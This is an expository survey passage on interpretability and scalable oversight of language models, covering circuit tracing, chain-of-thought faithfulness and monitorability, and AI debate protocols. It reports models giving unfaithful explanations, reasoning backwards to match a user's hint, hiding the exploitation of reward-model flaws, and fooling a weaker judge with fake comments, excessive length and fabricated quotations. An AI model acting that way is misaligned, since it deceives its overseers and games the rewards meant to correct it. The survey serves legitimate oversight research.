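McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the two methods are versions of one strategy. Suppose some units show that the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and others show that it leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The only number from 0 to 90 that fits both is 10. When the modulus is prime, the possible answers can't be divided into exact groups like these, but each frequency still narrows them down to an approximate group, and the right answer is the one that belongs to every group. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks of several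 designs and depths.

Both descriptions can be right, because whether two reasoners share a reasoning style depends on how much detail we include. McCracken and colleagues leave out the detail an overseer needs to tell which sums are likely to go wrong.

A computation can also look alien because the person reading it has chosen the wrong description. For years, networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every possible frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that they looked this way because multiplication was being analysed with a tool suited to addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so we can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁷, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. If we label the numbers by their exponents, the network turns out to use a simple method, adding on a clock again. These labels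 are the translation that was missing, and they are a bridging hypothesis in Christiano's sense.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model is too complicated to take apart by hand, so they used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, to replace parts of it with a more readable substitute trained to imitate them. The substitute is made of features, units that often stand for a recognizable idea, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The researchers traced which features led to which others, then tested the result by changing those features in the original model.

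In one of their examples, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The trace showed the features for Dallas activating the features for Texas, which combined with those for capitals to produce the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones in their place, Claude answered "Sacramento".

For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Its features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out only the last digit, using features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 and something like a memorized table entry that matches those endings to a sum ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

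Claude uses the same table entry even when nobody has asked it for a sum. In one text, it was predicting the year in which volume 36 of a journal was published. The year before the first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the entry does what they say it does.

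Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got 95. It said that it "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1", and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the trace for this conversation showed the same two paths as before and no carrying.

Claude could give this answer without being dishonest. It learned to explain addition from human explanations in its training data, and it learned to add through whatever adjustments made its predictions more accurate. Nothing in training required its explanation to match its method. People do something similar. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) recounts experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. When only the right hemisphere saw the instruction "walk", the patient got up and walked. The left hemisphere, which controls speech and had not seen the instruction, readily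 supplied a reason.

The explanation is still a good argument that 36 + 59 is 95, so someone can use it to check the answer. But it would mislead someone who wants to predict when Claude will make mistakes. A person who carries the one is most likely to make a mistake in sums that need a carry. With the two paths, any sum can come out wrong by ten if the estimate is off by more than five.

### Reasoning backwards from a hint

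Claude's explanation came after its answer. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this text can affect the answer. Lindsey and colleagues show that it can also misrepresent how the model reached that answer.

Researchers asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation, giving the cosine as 0.8 (the true value is about 0.755). The trace showed that it had divided the user's 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would lead to that answer. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's working changed to reach the new one. On an easier problem involving the square root of 64, Claude calculated 8 whatever the user suggested.

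Reading the computation can also help against a delegate with a hidden aim. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit known flaws in a reward model (a program that scores answers during training) and to keep quiet about doing so. One supposed flaw was giving higher scores to poems followed by a rhyme about the poem. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these flaws that was active in all 100 conversations they tried, but for only one of the same 100 messages without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features cut the chance of the extra rhyme from about 48% to about 12%. But Lindsey and colleagues already knew what the model was hiding, which an overseer usually wouldn't.

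Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their study has serious limits. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes that capture a small part of what the model does. The traces describe the substitute model, which imitates the original imperfectly. They also don't explain attention, the part of the model that determines which earlier words to use, so they don't show why Claude used the user's 4. The examples show that a model's written reasoning can differ from its computation, but not how often it does.

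### Faithfulness and monitorability

Most overseers cannot see a trace of the model's computation and must rely on its written reasoning. Whether that reasoning is good enough depends on its faithfulness and monitorability. Faithfulness is how closely a stated explanation reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well an overseer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from the visible reasoning.

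An explanation can be faithful to a model's computation without being useful to an overseer, or the reverse. A printout of every number inside a model would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to spot bad behaviour. If a model wrote "the user wants 4, so I'll say 4", it would leave out almost everything else about how it reached its answer, but it would tell the overseer what they needed to know.

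Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that researchers often test one of these properties and draw conclusions about the other. They also distinguish four tiers of access, because studies that examine quite different material can sound alike.

| Tier | What the overseer sees |
|---|---|
| I | The model's internal activity |
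| II | The raw written reasoning |
| III | A summary or filtered version of the reasoning |
| IV | The explanation given to the user |

Each step down the table can lose information. A company's summary of its model's reasoning may leave out the hesitations and changes of mind that would have warned a reader, and may make the reasoning sound more coherent than it was. Claude's account of carrying the one belongs to tier IV, and researchers needed tier I access to find out that it was wrong.

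Faithfulness and monitorability need different evidence. To show that a step in the reasoning is faithful, a researcher has to find its content in the model's activity and show that changing that activity changes the answer. Showing that a behaviour is monitorable requires testing a particular monitor on new cases and comparing it with a simple baseline. The result depends partly on the monitor, since a better one may succeed where another failed.

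Li and colleagues illustrate this with two experiments. In the first, a language model looked for security flaws in computer code. They found a direction in the model's activity that correlated with identifying a flaw, and removing it changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Removing random directions changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. This is modest evidence that the stated step had some influence. But even with the code, the reasoning and the correct answer, a jury of three other language models could not judge the analyses reliably. It gave exactly the right grade 42% of the time, whereas calling every analysis correct would have been right 53% of the time.

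The jury unanimously accepted the claim in one analysis that text could overflow its allotted memory if it contained a certain null character. Two human reviewers rejected the claim because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the first such character, so the measured length is the length they copy. The jury had all the information it needed to work this out.

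In the second experiment, the monitor correctly judged, on a small set of cases, whether a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer. Seven analyses of the model's activity found no compact mechanism behind the change, so there was no evidence that the reasoning was faithful. The monitor may not have needed the reasoning, since a rule that used only the final answer did equally well.

Both experiments are small, and the first gives only weak evidence of faithfulness. But the argument for separate evidence doesn't depend on them, because it follows from what the two words mean.

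### Do models mention the hints they use?

A common way to test written reasoning is to slip a hint into a question and see whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) did this with 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from a broad academic test and 198 on graduate-level science. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. One kind of hint exploited the model's tendency to agree with the user. Others hid the answer in a visual pattern or in data attached to the question, or gave the model information it should not have had.

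Young counted only the 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer, about 29% of the answers with hints. He used an automatic search for telltale phrases and a panel of three language models to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method mattered more than model size. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time, and hints that appealed to agreement with the user 53.9% of the time.

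Young's design follows an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who in 2025 found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Even so, models that reason at length before answering seem better at this than models that don't. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mention such influences significantly more often, even after allowing for false positives.

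The percentages depend heavily on the scoring method. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about agreeing with the user, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. An answer can also change to the hinted option for a reason other than the hint, in which case there is no influence to acknowledge.

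A simple keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this to mean that the models recognize the hint and then suppress it. That may be right, but final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, an overseer who sees only the final answers will miss most of the acknowledgements in the private reasoning.

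The quantity Young calls faithfulness better fits the definition of monitorability. When a model's output mentions a hint, the reader learns one useful fact. But the model may have used the hint in a way quite unlike its description, and this experiment would not reveal that.

### Is written reasoning getting harder to monitor?

Šekrst summarizes four reasons, due to Korbak and colleagues, why models' reasoning might become less useful to overseers:

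- Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning in readable language.
- Developers may train the reasoning itself to be short or pleasant to read, which changes the text without changing what the model does.
- Training on the final answers can change the reasoning by accident, because the same network writes both.
- New kinds of model may do their reasoning in numbers and never write it down.

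A model trained against a monitor may also learn to hide its misbehaviour from it.

These are reasons to expect a decline, but they don't show that one has happened. Young's highest score went to a model released in December 2025, so newer models do not always conceal more, though one model is not enough to establish a trend.

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested part of the second reason. Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so developers train models to keep it short. Lewis-Lim and colleagues applied three methods of doing this to three small models. The first cuts off reasoning that exceeds a limit, the second trains the model to hit a target length, and the third rewards answers that are shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

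They measured faithfulness by whether the reasoning helps someone predict what the model will do next. A second model sees a question and the first model's answer, then predicts the first model's answer to a related question. It does this with and without the first model's reasoning. If its accuracy is a_without and a_with, the score is

(a_with − a_without) / (1 − a_without).

For example, a predictor whose accuracy rises from 60% to 72% has closed 30% of the gap to perfect accuracy. The three models scored between 29.8% and 38.4% before the training. The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training setting. In one of the other four, it rose from 29.8% to 33.1%, even though the reasoning was 65% shorter.

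Much of the fall seems to have come from models giving less consistent answers. Before training for brevity, one model predicted diabetes for every patient with blood glucose in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the rest, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After the training, it still treated glucose as the main risk, but it predicted diabetes for about half of the patients with intermediate glucose and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Its score on this task dropped from 76.7% to 11.8%. No explanation can let a reader predict an answer that changes from one attempt to the next. So this drop doesn't show that the reasoning had become a worse account of the computation behind each answer.

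The training mostly preserved monitorability. Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave the models cues such as a user's political leanings, or the claim that most of a doctor's colleagues favoured a certain diagnosis. Another model then read only the reasoning and judged whether the cue had changed the answer. It did about as well as before the training, except where the training had drastically shortened the reasoning. This is encouraging, but a model needs only a sentence to report that it followed a suggestion. Shorter reasoning might leave out more when the behaviour takes many steps to describe.

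Developers can also train models directly to be easier to monitor. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained two small models to write a marker followed by their current answer whenever that answer changed during their reasoning. To make the training examples, they interrupted the models at each step and asked for an immediate answer. The trained models did at least as well as the originals on competition mathematics and in two simulated worlds.

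In one of these worlds, the model had to reach objects while avoiding hazards such as water or lava. A simple program read the marked answers and substituted the last safe move whenever the model settled on an unsafe one. This raised the success rate from 46% to 96%. Language models did the same monitoring poorly. The program had the advantage of rules for telling safe moves from unsafe ones, and an overseer often has no such rules. The markers also show only what the model would answer at each point, not why.

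### Turning a model's activity into words

If a model's written reasoning leaves things out, an overseer with tier I access can try to recover them from the model's activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July, introduces a tool for this called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when we nudge each input. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures the average effect, across many contexts, of a pattern of activity on what the model later writes. This identifies the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it goes on to mention them.

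Gurnee and colleagues compare these concepts to a global workspace, a theory from neuroscience in which a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning and the rest is not. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who can describe a mental picture but has no access to the circuits that control breathing. Dehaene and Naccache write in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), that the reportable concepts lie in a band of the model's middle layers. An overseer can use the lens without settling whether any of this amounts to consciousness.

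The lens could help when a model recognizes a hint but doesn't mention it, since the hint may be among the concepts the model is ready to express. It is less likely to help with 36 + 59, because a tool that looks for reportable concepts will miss the two paths if they belong to the processing that the model can't report. Claude might be ready to say "carry the one" without doing any carrying in its computation.

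A list of concepts is also hard to interpret. The word "lava" might mean that a model is planning to avoid lava or to walk into it. Researchers have therefore trained language models to describe another model's activity in full sentences. These descriptions are easier to read, but a model that has learned to write plausible ones can invent details that aren't in the activity, even if it is a copy of the model it describes. The Alignment Research Center's reporter has the same problem, since an answer that people find believable can earn as much reward as a true one.

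Even an accurate description of a model's activity may contain nothing that an overseer could not have read in the model's written reasoning. In the experiment on security flaws, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's activity whether its reasoning had included certain steps, such as following data through the program. The classifiers did well, but classifiers that saw only the written text did about as well. The model was rereading its own reasoning at the time, so its activity contained what the text said.

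So a description of a model's activity needs the kind of test Lindsey and colleagues applied to Claude's representation of Texas. If a tool indicates that a model is relying on a user's suggestion, an overseer can suppress that activity and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the description may be made up, or the model may have had a second route to the same answer. In the Dallas example, Claude had a second route, a weaker connection from Dallas to Austin that didn't pass through Texas.

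## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

An overseer who can't look inside a model can ask a second model to criticize the first model's answer. The critic may also be wrong or dishonest, so the first model needs a chance to reply. The overseer then judges an argument between two systems that may both know more than the overseer does. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on such arguments. Christiano also saw debate as a possible way to approximate his overseer, who knows whatever the delegate knows.

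In the proposed zero-sum game, two agents see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent said the most useful true things. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. One agent, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each agent raises only the objection it expects to be decisive, so the judge follows just one branch of an argument that might have thousands.

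Irving and colleagues compare debate to a game of Go. A beginner can't tell whether AlphaZero's move is good, but two copies of AlphaZero can play on from it, and the beginner can count the score at the end. Outside games, the method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat the truth of this claim in a given setting as an empirical question.

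### What a perfect debate can settle

With a certificate, such as a pair of factors, the judge checks one object and nobody replies. Irving and colleagues prove that if two debaters reply to each other and both play perfectly, a judge who can do only fairly short calculations will reach the right answer to any question that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer would take. ("Fairly short" and "moderate" mean that the time and the memory grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.) Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that this class of questions, called PSPACE, is larger than the class whose answers have certificates the same judge could check.

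Perfect play would require unlimited computing power, so Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and don't expect real systems to answer every such question. A small example shows how a debate shortens the judge's work.

Suppose a calculation has 1,024 steps, each of which multiplies the current number by 37, adds 11 and keeps the last four digits. Alice makes a mistake at step 700 and carries the wrong number through the remaining steps. She announces the final number, and Bob says it is wrong. The judge has time to check only one step. In each round, Alice states the number halfway through the disputed stretch. If Bob accepts it, the mistake must come later, and if he rejects it, earlier.

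| Round | Halfway point | Is Alice's number right there? | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Yes | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

Alice and Bob now agree that the number after step 699 is 3,127, and Alice says the next one is 5,720. The judge works out 3,127 × 37 + 11 = 115,710, which ends in 5,710, so Alice loses. A calculation of a million steps would take only ten more rounds. Alice can't avoid losing by inventing numbers for the halfway points, because a stretch that starts with a right number and ends with a wrong one always has a half that does the same.

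The halving method works only if Bob can tell whether Alice's number is right at each halfway point. Here he can, because he has done the calculation himself. The debaters also have to stand by what they said earlier, and any facts they show the judge must be genuine. Irving and colleagues add that the method fails if the steps involve chance.

The judge must also get the last step right. A judge who errs at random on 1% of steps will decide 99% of these debates correctly, but would almost certainly make a mistake if they did all 1,024 steps alone. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because a dishonest Alice can put her mistake in a kind of step that the judge always gets wrong, much as the program that beat KataGo steered games towards the rings that KataGo misjudged.

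So the judge doesn't have to reason the way Alice does, but Bob has to be able to follow her reasoning. Bob is usually a copy of the same model, which can follow Alice's reasoning but may also miss whatever she misses. KataGo, for example, trained for years against copies of itself without learning to protect those rings.

### Errors that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano describe tests of debate in *Debate update*, in which people served as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and had no fix for it.

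Factoring shows how a debater can defend a false claim without her opponent being able to locate the error. Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Bob can run a quick test that proves it isn't prime, but the judge doesn't understand the test, and it doesn't reveal the factors, which Bob has no practical way to find. Alice then splits her claim in two, saying that there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which. To expose the error by repeatedly halving the range, he would have to guess the correct half about 1,000 times in a row. Alice can argue this way without knowing the factors herself.

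The judge could learn this particular test, but many arguments have no such test, and Bob may have good but only general reasons to think the conclusion is false. The judge can't reject every long argument in which Bob fails to find a mistake, because an honest Alice may also need a long argument that neither side can fully check.

An earlier protocol, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), lets an honest debater win with limited computation. But the debaters have to write out the argument in full, in a form a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this form can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own version of the argument is short.

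In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob's new role is to estimate the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she can't find an estimate that is clearly too high or too low, Bob wins.

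Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 subclaims, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 99.9% probability of being true. These probabilities imply that one subclaim is false on average, which is enough to undermine a conclusion that needs all of them. Alice can't show that any of the probabilities is wrong, because she knows no more than Bob about where the error is.

But Bob can do the same to an honest Alice. Even if all 1,000 subclaims are true, she may be unable to fault an estimate of 99.9% for each, because it is so close to the truth. Yet if the subclaims are independent, those estimates imply only a 37% chance that her conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument easily meets this requirement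 if its conclusion would still hold with any 100 of its 1,000 subclaims false. In their software example, Alice supports her code with many tests, so Bob's doubts about any one test don't matter much.

The theorems show that an honest Alice can always win if she has a stable argument whose subclaims she can settle. An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, with computing effort comparable to hers, even if her argument is unstable. So the protocol rejects a true claim that has only unstable arguments. The first version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and a revision dated July 2026 corrects the error. The theorems apply when both sides play well, and training may not get real models to do so.

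A long mathematical proof looks unstable in this sense, since one false step can ruin it. Lean's kernel suits such a proof better because it checks every step.

### When the judge lacks the text

Experiments with language models have mostly used much simpler debates, with a few rounds of argument and no halving. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave two models a science-fiction story and a question about it with two possible answers. Each model argued for one answer over three rounds. The judge had not seen the story, but a tool marked the quotations that really came from it. For comparison, they also tested "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, while the judge asks questions.

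| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

These are large gains, and people in earlier tests who could read the stories scored about 89%. But the judges lacked only information. Once a debater quoted the right sentence from the story, an ordinary reader could understand it, and the tool guaranteed that the quotation was genuine. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in a 2023 study with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the same story can show the judge that evidence.

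### When the judge lacks the skill

The gains are smaller and less consistent when the judge has all the information but can't work out the answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time, and debate did not consistently beat judges who answered the question themselves.

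*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer comparison. One model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argued for its own solution. In the debates, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. Neither had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. Elasky and colleagues scored the judge on how well it recognized both right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised this score by about 14 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no real difference for the other two.

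The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. For instance, a critic of a computer program might give an input on which the program fails, and the judge can confirm the failure by tracing what the program does with that input. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They also found that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so the benefit came from a single critique.

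*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people judged debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on unfamiliar subjects such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while the accuracy of judges who heard from a single consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Groups that combined their verdicts by weighted voting rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate worked better than a single adviser when people judged claims about COVID-19, even if they had strong prior beliefs.

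AI judges gained less from debate in Carro and colleagues' experiments. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, though the fall may be due to chance. The weakest judges may need a different format. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average when the two advisers worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win, but stronger judges did slightly worse.

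### Training against a weaker judge

A model trained on a judge's verdicts will learn to give whatever answers the judge favors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues studied this problem in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model's verdicts are the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not have the correct answers.

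Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. It inserted comments that looked like the judge's own, eventually in almost every solution, and its accuracy declined while its reward kept rising. In the debate version, the model also played a critic that was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is modest, but it lasted, which matters because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

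The critic could fool the judge too. With no limit on length, it wrote more and more and soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think training a model to debate will normally teach it to fool the judge unless developers restrict the players.

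When the judge's reasoning was disabled, the critic fabricated quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, possibly because their critics had not been trained to win and so had less incentive to mislead the judge.

### Training solutions to be easy to check

Another approach is to train the delegate to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), where legibility means that reasoning is clear and easy to check. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that it accepted. They then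 retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

The verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although only the small model had checked solutions during training. But they became less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. An overseer therefore benefits only if it has reason to think that the delegate learned to be helpful. The method also needs problems with known answers for training, and the helpful prover has to stay helpful on problems without them.

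A model trained to be both right and easy to check solves fewer problems than one trained only to be right. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) calls this loss the legibility tax and tries to avoid it by using two models. A fixed model solves the problem, and a second learns to translate the solution into a form that the verifier can check. The solutions became somewhat easier to follow without any loss of accuracy, but nobody has yet measured at scale how much this helps people. The translation also has to be faithful to the original. When ChatGPT turned a wrong proof into a correct one in Lean, the result was easy to check, but the user learned nothing from it about the argument they had asked about.

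### Persuasion with and without an opponent

All these methods depend on truth having some advantage with the judge. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In nearly 19,000 text conversations, AI systems and people tried to change the opinions of volunteers. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues in advance. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with an AI system increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser by about 7 pence.

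The AI systems seem to have won by making more fact-checkable claims, about 37 per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues made them write at human length and speed, they made only about 12 and did no better than elite debaters who had practised against them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also hardly more likely to suspect a speaker of lying when a larger share of the speaker's claims was inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05).

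These listeners heard one side of a political question. Their position was closest to that of a judge in consultancy, except that policy questions often have no correct answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) covers questions that have correct answers. It was harder for models to talk people out of true beliefs they held confidently. When people were unsure, the models were equally persuasive whether they argued for the truth or for a falsehood. Overseers are likely to be unsure about the questions on which they most need a delegate's help.

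More persuasive models can make a judge more accurate when they argue against an opponent. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. The judge's accuracy fell as lone consultants became more persuasive but rose as debaters did, because debaters improved more when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that training models to win debates made judges more accurate, while training them to persuade without an opponent did not. Both studies used questions about a text that the debaters could quote.

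Even a weaker model can help protect people from a manipulative one. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) found that a manipulative model steered users to its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warning, but only 30.4% of the time when a less capable model privately warned them.

An opponent doesn't remove the effect of rhetoric altogether. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

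The 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of an average trick, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the other side's statements unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or object to the jargon. A trained debater would, but it might also learn its own tricks.

A shift of this size matters more when the honest side's initial advantage is small. If the dishonest side gained 8.6 points in every debate, the human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment would still be right about 79% of the time, while those in Carro and colleagues' experiment would be right about 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The tasks differ too much for these figures to be predictions, but the figures suggest that debate is most vulnerable when the judge can't look anything up.

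The encouraging debate results also come from short debates. Khan and colleagues limited each transcript to 900 words, and Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words. Without such limits, the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues won by writing more, much as the AI systems in the persuasion study won by making more claims.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic that can tell right solutions from wrong ones can convince the judge. They trained a critic on the correct answers, and it learned to make this distinction accurately. When they then rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge changed its verdict too rarely or too erratically for the critic to learn from. If so, a more accurate critic will help only if the judge improves too.

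## Comparing errors: people, AI models and AI judges

In Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, the solver, the critic and the judge all came from Google's Gemini 2.5 family. Such a judge may overlook the solver's error because it would have made the same one, but it may also more easily see what the solver was doing. We need a way to measure resemblance before we can find out whether an overseer does better by resembling the delegate.

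### Counting shared errors

Accuracy alone doesn't measure it. Two students who each score 90% in an exam may have missed the same questions or completely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed comparing reasoners item by item. Their measure, error consistency, is how far two reasoners are right and wrong on the same items, beyond what their accuracies predict by chance:

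k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

"Observed" is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their errors were unrelated. By chance, two reasoners who are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, then k = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A k of 0 means that their errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and a k of 1 means that they are wrong on exactly the same items.

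Suppose a delegate answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. An equally accurate overseer answers the same questions and objects whenever the two answers differ.

| k | Delegate's errors that the overseer catches | Right answers that the overseer disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

So an overseer with the same errors as the delegate never objects, and its approval adds no information.

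*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that when two reasoners are equally accurate, k equals the fraction of items on which one copies the other's answer, if it answers independently on the rest. At k = 0.5, the overseer copies 50 of the delegate's 100 errors, makes 5 of the other 50 by coincidence, and catches the remaining 45.

The measure is harder to interpret when accuracies differ. Reasoners who are right 90% and 60% of the time can be both right or both wrong on at most 70% of items, so their k can't exceed 0.29 however similar their errors are. If one never makes a mistake, k is zero whatever the other does.

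### People compared with machines

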